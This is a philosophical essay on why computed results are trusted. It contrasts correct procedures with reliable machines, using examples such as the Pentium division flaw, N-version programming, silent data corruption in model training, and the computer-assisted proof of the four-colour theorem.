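# Why computed results are trusted: checking the procedure rather than the machine, and what this means for statistical models

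## Procedure, machine and specification: what a computed result depends on

A computed result is an answer that a person or machine gets by carrying out a fixed series of exact steps. People rely on such results to pay taxes and fly aircraft, and hardly anyone redoes the work. Philosophers have considered two grounds for this confidence. The first is that the steps are demonstrably the right ones, so whoever follows them correctly must get the right answer. The second is that the device has a good record, roughly as a thermometer or an honest witness might. Both grounds are usually available for an ordinary computer, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. For a neural network, a mathematical function whose settings come from examples rather than from a programmer, the record may be the only ground.

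### One sum, done three ways

A person multiplying 17 × 24 on paper might split 24 into 20 and 4, work out 17 × 4 = 68 and 17 × 20 = 340, and add the two to get 408. If asked why 408 is right, she can point to the page. Each line comes from the multiplication table or a rule for adding, and the method works because 17 × (20 + 4) equals 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, a rule that holds for any numbers. A reader who distrusts her can check the lines without knowing anything about her.

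A pocket calculator shows only the answer, 408, and the reasons to believe it are more mixed. Its designers built in a method of multiplying that somebody could prove correct, like the method on paper. But the user has probably never seen such a proof, and it wouldn't show that her particular calculator works. Most people would probably say they trust the answer because calculators don't get sums like this wrong, which is an appeal to calculators' track record.

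Suppose somebody fits a neural network to thousands of multiplication problems with their answers, leaving out 17 × 24, and then gives it that problem. The network outputs 408. (A present-day chatbot might write out its working or use a calculator program, which would change the case, but this network does neither.) Nobody gave the network a rule for multiplying. It may have learned something equivalent to a correct rule, but somebody would have to investigate to find out, because the answer alone doesn't show this. Its owner can say how often it was right on other problems. If it got 990 out of 1,000 right, that is a good reason to lean towards 408, but a different kind of reason from the working on the page.

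### The terms, with the sum as the example

A *procedure*, or algorithm, is a finite set of exact steps, such as long multiplication, described without reference to what carries them out. Computer scientists have never agreed on a full definition, but the best-known list of requirements is Donald Knuth's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* (2013) reproduces. Knuth requires a procedure to stop after finitely many steps. Each step must be unambiguous, which rules out an instruction like "season to taste", and basic enough that a person with pencil and paper could in principle do it exactly.

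The *medium* is whatever physically carries out a procedure, such as a person with paper, a chip or an abacus. A *program* is a procedure written in a language that a machine can run, such as the multiplication code in a calculator. One procedure can run on many media. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how programmers can write the same algorithm in several languages, translate each version into the codes of different processors, and install the result on any number of machines. This is a large part of the appeal of trusting procedures, because a single proof that long multiplication gives the product applies whether the procedure is carried out in a schoolroom or on a chip.

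A chip that works in binary would split 24 into 16 and 8 instead of 20 and 4, and add 272 to 136. Whether this is the same procedure as the one on paper depends on when two procedures count as the same, which has no settled answer. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise criterion could capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. One version uses division and the other repeated subtraction. The second takes more steps, and a child who can't yet divide could follow it, yet most mathematicians call both versions Euclid's. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023), however, proposes a definition for one family of programming languages, based on the record of steps that a program goes through as it runs. The answer seems to matter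 little for trust. Either way, the binary method needs a proof that it gives the product, and that proof applies to every device that runs the method.

The proof would have to show that the procedure meets its *specification*, an exact statement of what it has to deliver. Here, the specification is to return *a* × *b* for any two whole numbers *a* and *b*. The philosopher Raymond Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If a calculator disagrees with its specification, the calculator is at fault. This differs from a scientist's model of the weather, which the scientist revises when it disagrees with the weather.

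*Verification* is showing that a procedure, a program or an answer meets its specification. Proving that long multiplication returns *a* × *b* for every pair is verification, and so is checking one page of working to confirm that 17 × 24 = 408. *Validation* is finding out whether the specification captures what people wanted, for instance whether the person who asked for 17 × 24 needed a product at all. No proof can settle that, because it is an empirical question about people.

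The remaining terms concern the grounds for belief. A *derivation* is a chain of steps, each allowed by a stated rule, that leads from accepted starting points to a result. The written steps from 17 × 4 = 68 to 408 are a short example. *Reliability* is the proportion of a source's results that are correct under stated conditions. The network above was 99 per cent reliable on its 1,000 test problems, but if all of those had two-digit factors, the figure is very little evidence of how reliable it is on problems with five-digit factors.

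*Warrant* is whatever entitles someone to hold a belief. It is *empirical* if its force comes from observation, and *a priori* if it does not. The network's owner clearly has empirical warrant for 408, because that warrant rests on a count of past successes. On the usual view, the person with the paper has a priori warrant, because although she needs her eyes to read the figures, arithmetic makes 408 right. It is much less obvious which kind a calculator's user has, and philosophers disagree about it.

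### Four ways for a result to be wrong

Suppose a group of 17 people wants theatre tickets at £24 each, and a clerk bills them £408. The arithmetic is correct, but the theatre charges parties of more than 15 only £21 a head, so the bill should have been £357. The error is in the specification, "number of tickets times full price", and multiplying more carefully would produce the same wrong bill.

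A procedure can also be wrong when the specification is right. A child who has learned long multiplication without the rule for shifting the second row will calculate 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 4 = 68 and 17 × 2 = 34 to get 102. The child will keep making this mistake, and a teacher who has spotted the missing rule can predict the wrong answers. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) follows a small program for factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24) from specification to code to machine, and notes that a designer might write a sum instead of a product. The program would then return 11 for 4 every time, on every machine.

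In faulty execution, by contrast, the steps are right but are carried out incorrectly. Someone who knows the method might forget to carry the 2 in 7 × 4 = 28, write 48 instead of 68, and get 388. If she repeats the calculation, she will probably get 408. Chips also have faults of this kind, some temporary and some permanent.

Finally, the input may be wrong. If the user types 71 instead of 17, a flawless calculator will show 1704. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, repeats Charles Babbage's story that people had twice asked him whether his mechanical calculator, the Difference Engine, would give the right answers if somebody put in the wrong figures. Babbage couldn't understand the confusion behind the question.

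Philosophers call these failures miscomputation. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, said the subject had received too little attention and classified such errors. Malfunction, as philosophers of technology usually understand it, is only one type in their classification. They divide errors mainly into errors of design and errors of functioning. A wrong specification or procedure is an error of design, for which whoever made the system is to blame; faulty execution is an error of functioning. Wrong input is harder to classify. Gualtiero Piccinini lists incorrect usage as one of five kinds of miscomputation, whereas Dewhurst counts it as a design error, but only by stretching "designer" to include the user.

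Dewhurst goes further and denies that any of these is, strictly speaking, a case of a machine computing wrongly. He attributes design errors to people. For hardware faults, he imagines a component that should output a signal only when both of its inputs are on (an AND gate). After some physical change, it outputs a signal when either is on (an OR gate). He grants that the component has malfunctioned, but argues that it now computes OR correctly, because a component can follow only the rule its physical structure embodies.

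Dewhurst doesn't want people to give up the word "miscomputation", but his argument relies on the fact that nothing in the altered gate itself makes OR a mistake. OR is a mistake only by the standard of a specification that people set, so anyone who calls a computed result right or wrong has to say which specification they mean. A proof that a procedure is correct rules out only one of the four errors, the child's 102.

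### Hume on certain rules and fallible faculties

Long before there were electronic machines, people knew that a correct procedure could be carried out incorrectly. The Scottish philosopher David Hume opens *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), with this point: "In all demonstrative sciences the rules are certain and infallible", but the faculties that apply them are fallible and tend to stray. His doubt was about the person reasoning, since earlier in the *Treatise* he singles out algebra and arithmetic as the only sciences in which a chain of reasoning can be of any length and stay exact.

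Hume concluded from this that, since people make mistakes, anyone who finishes a calculation should also consider how often similar calculations have gone wrong, and that the confidence that remains can only be a matter of probability. In his words, "all knowledge degenerates into probability". He points to merchants, who seldom rely on the certainty of numbers or the accountant's skill alone, and get extra security from the way they lay out their books. He applies the argument to easy sums too, because a long addition can be shortened bit by bit until only two numbers remain, and probability doesn't turn into certainty at any point along the way.

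Hume then took the argument further. An estimate of one's own reliability is itself a fallible judgement, so its reliability must be estimated too, and so on without end. Each new doubt weakens the belief, he says, until none remains. This step is weak, because an endless series of reductions need not add up to a total loss. If a tenth of the original amount is taken away, then a hundredth of it, then a thousandth, and so on, eight ninths will always be left. Hume's own mathematician also grows more confident each time he runs over his proof. Hume did not think that anybody could live by the sceptical conclusion. People go on believing their sums because by nature they cannot help it, and he took this to show that belief depends more on feeling than on reasoning.

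The first step is harder to dismiss, and it isn't specific to computers. In the merchant's counting-house, the rules of arithmetic are the procedure and the clerk is the medium. Because the clerk can make mistakes, we have to ask how far a correct rule supports the answer he produces. The same question applies when a chip replaces the clerk, and it arises as soon as somebody writes down a rule for others to follow.

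### How a trained model produces an answer

A trained model complicates this because nobody writes down the rule it follows. A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, usually called weights. It combines a list of input numbers with the weights by multiplying, adding and applying some simple fixed functions, then passes the results through further layers of the same kind to produce an output. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the outputs. For each of very many examples, the training program measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. The weights normally stay fixed after training. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. The surrounding software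 picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The pick often involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

Everything in that description is an ordinary procedure. Engineers can specify and verify both the training program and the program that runs the finished network. But the network can still give 418 for 17 × 24 even if the chip carries out every internal multiplication correctly, the input is right and the specification is clear. The error is then in the weights, which no person wrote as steps for multiplying and which come with no derivation of the correct answer, 408.

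## Faulty machines and faulty procedures

The network that answers 418 on a faultless chip is an example of a more general problem, which is that a better machine would produce the same wrong answer. There is an argument from this to the conclusion that correct procedures are the more basic ground for trusting computed results:

1. A perfectly reliable medium that runs a wrong procedure gives wrong answers reliably.
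2. If errors of execution are independent of each other, people can make them as rare as they like by repeating the work.
3. Repetition does nothing against an error in the procedure.
4. So what makes the answer right is the procedure, and the reliability of the medium is a condition for getting that answer.

A "reliable medium" here is one that carries out its steps correctly, whatever those steps are. The opening premise holds only for inputs that the procedure gets wrong, and a wrong procedure is rarely wrong for every input. The child who never learned to shift the second row still gets 17 × 4 right, because that problem has no second row.

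### Repeating the work

Suppose a machine makes a mistake in one run out of 1,000, independently of its other runs. We run it three times and accept any answer that appears at least twice, so we can accept a wrong answer only if at least two runs go wrong. If *p* is the chance of a mistake in one run, the chance of exactly two mistakes is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and the chance of three is *p*³, which add up to 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.001, this is about 3 in 1,000,000. With five runs, it falls to about 1 in 100 million. These figures slightly overstate the risk for a calculation like 17 × 24, because two faulty runs would seldom produce the same wrong number.

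If the procedure itself is wrong for this input, three runs that follow it correctly will all give the same wrong answer. The majority will be wrong however many such runs there are.

The calculation for execution errors assumes that the vote counter never fails. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. In his networks of simple parts, each part fails with some fixed probability *ε*, including the part that takes the majority of three lines. If each line is wrong with probability *η*, the output is wrong with probability *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³). If the part that takes the majority is as unreliable as the machine above, the output is wrong about 1.003 times in 1,000, slightly more often than without voting. A system whose answer comes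 out of one last part can't be more reliable than that part.

Von Neumann got round this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires and each part with many copies. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7 per cent are on, and anything in between is a malfunction. Errors would build up as signals pass from bundle to bundle, so he followed each working stage with a restoring stage, which shuffles the wires and pushes a bundle that is mostly on closer to fully on. He estimated that if each part failed once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires would malfunction in nearly 3 per cent of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in 2 or 3 out of 10 billion.

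So execution errors can become as rare as anyone likes, but only under demanding conditions. In this design, if the parts fail more than about 1.07 per cent of the time, no bundle is large enough. Even with better parts, the bundles must be very large. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 copies of everything to run eight hours between errors, which he thought impractical with the technology of the day. According to Gács (1986), reliable computation from unreliable parts needs massive parallelism because information stored anywhere decays unless something actively maintains it. The parts also have to fail independently and at a constant rate, an assumption that von Neumann chose for its simplicity and said was unrealistic.

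In his method for building such a machine, the designer first draws a network for the desired function as though all the parts were perfect, then replaces its wires with bundles. If she has drawn a network for the wrong function, the bundles will reliably compute that wrong function.

### The Pentium's missing table entries

Intel released its Pentium processor in 1993. To divide quickly, the chip used a version of long division that looks up each digit of the answer in a table of 2,048 entries. The method allows negative digits, so a later digit can correct an earlier one that is slightly too high. For example, a 3 in the tens place followed by −1 in the ones place makes 29. Five entries held 0 instead of 2, an error too large to correct this way, so a division that used one of them gave a wrong answer.

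The best-known example is 4195835 ÷ 3145727. The correct answer begins 1.33382045, but the magazine column *Undocumented Corner* reported that a flawed Pentium gave 1.333739068902. Multiplying that by 3145727 gives about 4195579, which is 256 too small. Thomas Nicely, a professor of number theory, found the flaw in 1994 when his results on prime numbers came out wrong. Three different Pentiums gave the wrong answer for 1 ÷ 824633702441, while his older computers gave the right one. Comparing the three Pentiums only with each other would not have revealed the error, because they all agreed.

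Whether this was a fault of the medium or the procedure depends on where one draws the line between them. For somebody writing a spreadsheet program, division is a single step that the chip performs. Even if her program was flawless, the medium performed one of its steps wrongly. For the chip's designers, division was itself a procedure that included the table, and the transistors carried out that procedure exactly.

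Accounts also differ on how the table came to be wrong. Intel said that a script had left out the five entries while transferring the table to the chip's circuitry. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table from the transistors visible under a microscope and counts 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. Their pattern fits a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end much better than it fits a copying error. Robert Colwell, the architect of a later Intel chip, recalled that engineers had shrunk a table taken from the previous chip, relying on a faulty proof that this was safe. His account can't be quite right, because the previous chip divided by a different method and had no such table.

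Whether a sound design was copied badly, as Intel said, or the design was wrong from the start, as the microscope analysis suggests, every flawed Pentium had the same table and failed on the same divisions every time. So the premise about repetition should cover anything that all the copies share, whether or not people would call it the procedure. Some of Intel's earlier 386 chips multiplied wrongly, but only at certain temperatures, voltages and clock speeds, because the circuit's layout left too little electrical margin. This was also a design error, but repeating the multiplication under different conditions could have exposed it.

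By most measures, the flawed Pentium divided numbers extremely reliably even though it used a wrong procedure, which is a problem for anyone who judges a machine only by its record. The flaw affected about one in 9 billion random divisions. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter it once in 27,000 years, although IBM, which sold a competing processor, said it could happen every few days.

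### Several procedures for one job

Nicely's older computers exposed the flaw because they divided by a different method. This suggests a better kind of repetition, called N-version programming, in which several people write separate programs for the same specification and the machine takes the majority answer. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* traces the method's appeal to the success of spare hardware. Copies of a part tend to wear out independently, but it isn't obvious that programmers' mistakes are also independent.

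Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

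Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

The specification doesn't seem to have caused the failures, since it had been used in an earlier experiment and Knight and Leveson had removed its ambiguities. Some parts of the problem were hard for everybody in the same way. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One version failed 231 times for this reason and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes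 no difference in exact mathematics but can give a different result when a computer rounds its numbers. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts were hardest.

Voting among different programs would still have helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen versions would fail together on about 37 tests in a million, while an average single version would fail on about 700. If the versions had failed independently, the figure for two failing together would have been about 1. So the premise that repetition does nothing against a faulty procedure holds when the same procedure is repeated, but using different procedures helps to the extent that their authors make different mistakes.

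It is less clear how far this result generalises. The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other applications and did not show the method to be useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very high reliability required of software on which lives depend.

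The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with many programs for one specification. If the same model writes all of them, they will probably share mistakes at least as often as the students' programs did.

### Chips that keep making mistakes

Companies with very large numbers of computers have found that hardware errors are too common to ignore and that a faulty chip does not always crash, though programmers often assume otherwise. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, described "mercurial cores" at Google, which are processor units that occasionally calculate something wrongly without any sign of an error. There were a few per several thousand machines, and the suspected cause was small manufacturing defects. Engineers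 call these unnoticed errors silent data corruption.

Later figures from Google are in the same range. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that manufacturers' tests miss defects in about 5,000 of every million chips, at least ten times the industry's targets, and that about 1,000 of every million silently corrupt data. In tests of processors known to be defective, the median rate was roughly one wrong output every 51 days of checking (820,000 per billion hours). For defective chips used in training models, it was about one every 45 days. Meta (2025) also puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of stray bit flips, such as those from cosmic rays. In one of Meta's cases, a single wrong computation made rows of data go missing.

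Errors cluster on particular chips, which matters more for the argument than how often they occur. Mitra and colleagues found that a defective chip keeps producing errors, though not necessarily every time it runs the same program, because its temperature, voltage and internal state vary. Suppose, for illustration, that one chip in 1,000 is defective and gets a certain calculation wrong half the time, while all the others always get it right. One run on a random chip is wrong 1 time in 2,000. Taking the majority result of three runs on that same chip is also wrong 1 time in 2,000, because on a defective chip the majority is wrong half the time, just as a single run is. With three randomly chosen chips, the majority is wrong less than 1 time in a million. Repeating a calculation therefore helps against manufacturing defects if the runs are on different chips. To help against a design flaw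 like the Pentium's, the chips must also have different designs.

Training a large model uses thousands of chips for weeks, so even rare defects show up. According to published reports collected on the web page *Silent data corruption*, Google saw data corruption every week or two, and Meta counted six cases in 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compares defective machines with healthy ones on exactly repeatable calculations, so any difference must be an execution error. Most models that finished training on defective machines performed about as well as those trained on a healthy one, but on some machines the error measure suddenly jumped, which in some cases ruined the model's weights.

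These faults don't look much like the independent random slips in von Neumann's model. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in a graphics processor of the kind used to train models, and found that the corrupted memory locations formed regular patterns. Only about 1 per cent of the corruptions produced infinities or the special code for "not a number", which are easy to notice, while the rest produced wrong numbers that looked ordinary.

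Attempts to detect these faults have had partial success. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports a detector that raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free training steps on two small language models. When its developers deliberately corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, it caught 86 per cent of the faults in one model and 78 per cent in the other, but with ten corrupted numbers it caught only 43 and 41 per cent. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that, after a fault is detected, repeating the latest training step can largely undo the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. Meta describes a more cautious method, which repeats randomly chosen steps on different machines and stops the training if the results disagree.

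All this makes the premise about independent errors less useful than it sounds, because engineers have to arrange that independence and can fail to do so. But it doesn't make the premise false, and the two sorts of error remain distinct. Repeating a training step can show that a chip multiplied two numbers wrongly, but it can't show whether the finished model will answer 408 or 418.

### Is reliability just as necessary?

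One objection is that the same argument could credit the machine instead of the procedure. A correct procedure gives wrong answers on an unreliable machine, and proving that long multiplication works does not repair a defective chip. If a right answer needs both a sound procedure and a machine that follows it, it seems arbitrary to credit the procedure with the result and treat the machine's reliability as a mere condition.

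The objection is right that reliability is necessary in practice, and that neither reliability nor a correct procedure can replace the other, but they contribute in different ways. Let *e* be the chance that the medium fails to carry out the steps correctly on a given run. If the procedure is right for that input, the answer will be right with a probability of at least 1 − *e*. If the procedure is wrong for that input, the answer can be right only if an error in execution happens to cancel the mistake, which has a probability of at most *e*. As *e* approaches zero, the probability of a right answer approaches 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A more reliable medium therefore makes the correctness of the result depend more on the procedure.

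The thesis must therefore be narrower than "trust the procedure, not the machine". When a medium has carried out a correct procedure, the procedure explains why the answer meets the specification, for every input it covers and on every medium. The medium's reliability makes it probable that it carried out the procedure. A wrong procedure can still give right answers. Nearly every user of a flawed Pentium got right answers because their divisions never reached a missing entry in the chip's lookup table.

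The thesis is about why an answer is right, but the person looking at the screen can't see whether this particular run went well. Any evidence she has that *e* is small comes from experience with machines. That leaves open whether the evidence has to be a premise in her reasoning or only has to be true in the background.

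## Whether the machine's reliability is a premise of the argument

If a person who accepts a computer's answer must use "this machine is reliable" as a premise, her conclusion is no more a priori than her evidence about machines. But she may be reasoning only about the numbers, in which case the machine's reliability is no more a part of her reasoning than the fact that she is awake. Philosophers have debated this mainly in connection with the four-color theorem, because every known proof of it needs a computer.

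### What the computer checked

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border match, provided every country is in one piece. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries. They argued, largely by hand, that this map would have to contain at least one of a long list of arrangements of countries, called configurations. They then needed a computer to check that the map couldn't contain any of them.

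Two easy cases illustrate the idea. If the smallest map needing five colours had a country with only three neighbours, we could merge that country into one of them, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then put the country back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so one is free, and the map didn't need five. If the country has four neighbours, they may use all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. We then start at the red neighbour and follow every chain of adjoining red and blue countries. If no chain reaches the blue neighbour, we can swap red and blue along these chains, which frees red for the country. If one does, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so we can swap green and yellow along the chains from the green neighbour, which frees green. Mathematicians call arrangements like these two reducible.

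Appel and Haken's configurations were much bigger, and some were surrounded by a ring of 14 countries. Such a ring can be coloured with four colours in 199,291 ways, not counting those that differ only in which colour is which. The program had to work out which of these colourings could be extended inwards, either directly or after swaps. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, give the number of configurations as 1,834 and the computing time as over a month. They simplify the task when they describe it as checking that 1,834 graphs could be coloured with four colours. Each configuration is easy to colour on its own, but it was hard to show that a colouring of everything outside it could always be adjusted to fit.

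Other mathematicians reduced the list to 633 configurations in the 1990s, but still needed a computer. As Duede and Davey point out, nobody has produced a proof that a person could check without a computer.

### Tymoczko's extra premise

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accept the theorem know it in a new way. Since none of them has followed the whole proof, their reasoning about the computer's part must go roughly like this:

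1. The computer reported that every configuration on the list is reducible.
2. Carefully written programs reliably give true results.
3. So every configuration on the list is reducible.

He took the premise about programs to be a claim about the reliability of a piece of scientific equipment, which nobody can establish by thought alone. He concluded that mathematicians do know the theorem, but only empirically, as if from an experiment. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote him as saying that this knowledge has to allow for "the uncertainty of our instruments, computer and program". He also thought that calling the result a theorem changes what "proof" means.

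His premise combines two claims, that the program's procedure is right and that the machine carried it out. The claim about the procedure is mathematical, so in principle somebody could prove it. Only the claim about the machine seems unavoidably empirical. James Fetzer started a separate dispute in 1988 about how far a proof that a procedure is right can cover a physical machine.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that this was nothing new. They agreed with Tymoczko that knowledge of the theorem is empirical, but thought mathematics had in some sense always been empirical. Anyone who relies on a long proof by hand relies on the people who checked it. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, using the colour swaps described above, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years until Percy Heawood found a mistake. Appel and Haken's proof also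 had an error in the part done by hand. A student, Ulrich Schmidt, found it in 1981, and Appel and Haken repaired it.

The comparison with proofs by hand can also support the opposite conclusion. If a hand proof can give a priori knowledge without a premise about how reliably people follow rules, it is unclear why a computer proof should need a premise about how reliably machines follow them. Which conclusion to draw depends on whether one is more confident that hand proofs give a priori knowledge or that computer proofs do not. To settle the question, we need an account of how someone can rely on a fallible process without using its reliability as a premise.

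### Relying on something without reasoning from it

The American philosopher Tyler Burge offered such an account in papers of 1993 and 1998. He started with memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may need a minor result and remember that she has already proved it. Her memory could be wrong, and she could learn how reliable it is only from experience, but she doesn't write "my memory is reliable" into the proof. As Duede and Davey explain it, she infers her next step from the reasoning she remembers, not from the fact that she remembers it. Otherwise, mathematical papers would have to include claims about their authors' memories.

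Burge calls this purely preservative memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* distinguishes it from remembering an experience and from recalling a fact. This kind of memory keeps the earlier steps, with whatever warrant they had, until the reasoner uses them. All reasoning takes time and therefore relies on memory. If relying on memory meant adding a premise about it, all reasoning would need such a premise, which Burge found unacceptable.

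In his terms, the mathematician has an *entitlement* to rely on her memory, which is a warrant that a person can have without being able to state or even understand it. Graham (2018) explains in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* that the ability she relies on must be reliable in normal conditions, but that she doesn't have to show that it is. The entitlement is also *defeasible*, meaning she can lose it. If her doctor tells her that a new drug affects her memory, she should check the minor result again. So an a priori warrant can give way to empirical evidence. Burge saw no contradiction in this, because he distinguished what supports a belief from what could undermine it.

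His 1998 paper applies the idea to Appel and Haken's computer. Duede and Davey, who defend this application, stress that the two men understood exactly what their program did. They could in principle have said at any moment which configuration it was on and how far it had got. It was doing what they would have done themselves, only faster. Duede and Davey call such a process *mathematically transparent*. On this view, Appel and Haken inferred the theorem from reasoning that the computer had done for them. They didn't need positive evidence that it was working properly, as long as they had no reason to think it wasn't.

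Burge doesn't extend this to thermometers. Someone reading a thermometer learns about the weather, and the thermometer does no reasoning for her. He also considers a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right, other people have good inductive grounds for believing her next result, but not the a priori warrant that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey add that believing her would not amount to mathematical knowledge.

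In a passage that Graham quotes, Burge says that people can know a theorem a priori on a mathematician's word, without knowing the proof, and that most of us once knew Pythagoras's theorem in this way. It isn't obvious how the genius fits with this view, which Burge held at the time. The requirement of transparency also seems to exclude most people who use computers. Someone who types 17 × 24 into a calculator without knowing how the chip multiplies is more like the genius's audience than like Appel and Haken.

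### Memory or witness?

Memory preserves a justification that the reasoner already had, but Appel and Haken had no justification for believing that configuration 734 was reducible until they saw the computer's output. In that respect, the computer is less like their memory than like a colleague who did part of the work and told them the result.

Burge would not have minded this comparison, because he thought people could also learn things a priori from what others tell them. He said that hearing the words was necessary but only made the message available, as memory makes the earlier steps of a deduction available. Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, argues that perception does more than this, and that the fact that somebody said something is part of the hearer's reason for believing it. She doesn't think her objection applies to memory, so she can still accept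 that deductive reasoning gives a priori knowledge. Malmgren (2013), in *A Priori Testimony Revisited*, contrasts testimony with reading a written proof, which can help a reader grasp a warrant that exists whether or not she has seen the proof.

*Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (Christensen and Kornblith, 1997) gives a good test for telling these cases apart. If someone grasps a geometrical proof with the help of a diagram and then learns that she hallucinated the diagram, she still has the proof. If Ben believes that there is a stop sign on the corner because Mary told him, and then learns that he hallucinated Mary's telling him, he no longer has a reason to believe it. A computer's report seems to be like Mary's, because Appel and Haken would have had no reason to accept their result if they had imagined the printout. Working out 17 × 24 on paper is more like the geometrical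 proof, since someone who followed the working would still have it if the paper turned out to be imaginary.

Christensen and Kornblith also challenge the contrast between testimony and instruments. Ben might learn that it is three o'clock from Mary or from a clock. Either way, he perceives symbols that stand for the time by convention, and he believes it is three o'clock without consciously reasoning about whether speakers or clocks are reliable. Christensen and Kornblith can't find even a rough distinction that would count Mary's word as an a priori source but exclude clocks and thermometers.

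Christensen and Kornblith also have doubts about memory. Psychologists have found that people partly reconstruct what they remember, using their other beliefs. Christensen and Kornblith imagine Sophie and Sam, who both remember that the Vikings reached America before Columbus but have forgotten how they learned it. Sophie retains the fact because it fits with what she learned on an excellent course, while Sam retains it because it fits with a crackpot's book, according to which the Vikings invented the light bulb. Sam's belief seems unjustified even though it is true and he first acquired it for good reasons. If the beliefs that sustain a memory affect its warrant in this way, and some of them are empirical, then the warrant may be partly empirical too. Christensen and Kornblith don't claim that this happens with every remembered piece of mathematics.

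By 2011, Burge had given up the view that anyone can learn something a priori from another person's word. He had earlier inferred that a hearer's warrant doesn't rest on perception, because she can keep it even when she misidentifies the words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to think that she keeps it only because of a massive presumption that perception is reliable. What people learn from each other is therefore always at least slightly empirical. This seems to apply to computers too, since his 1998 argument treats a printout as a kind of statement, and reading one requires perception.

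But Burge did not concede that the reliability of the source is a premise. He still holds that people are entitled to accept what others tell them without inferring it from anything. A belief can be empirical without depending on a premise about reliability. Someone who sees an apple on the table has an empirical belief, but she hasn't inferred it from the reliability of her eyes. Tymoczko can therefore be right that the theorem is known empirically even if he is wrong about how mathematicians reason.

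This still doesn't distinguish a computer from a thermometer, which people can also believe without inference. The difference that remains after these criticisms is in how someone can explain why the answer is right. Someone who knows the procedure can show why 408 is the product of 17 and 24, but if she is asked why a temperature reading of 19 degrees is right, she can only explain how the thermometer works and who calibrated it.

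### Tests before use

In Duede and Davey's view, testing the computer only established that it could carry out Appel and Haken's reasoning, and that reasoning was then the ground for the theorem. They accept that the tests were necessary and empirical. This seems to favour Tymoczko, since Appel and Haken would not have used an untested computer. But a firm might also test a clerk's arithmetic before hiring him, and his test score would not be one of the figures he uses to calculate a bill.

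This answer works best for somebody who has never had a reason for doubt. Malmgren describes a case in which one professor tells her about a theorem he has just proved, and another tells her that the first is highly unreliable. Later, she catches the second professor spreading lies to discredit his colleague. She can believe the theorem again, but her knowledge of it depends partly on having caught the liar, so it isn't a priori. A Pentium owner who had read about the missing table entries and then tried a few divisions to test her own chip was in much the same position. Engineers who know that about one chip in a thousand silently corrupts data may always be in this position, although whether so small a risk cancels an entitlement is debatable.

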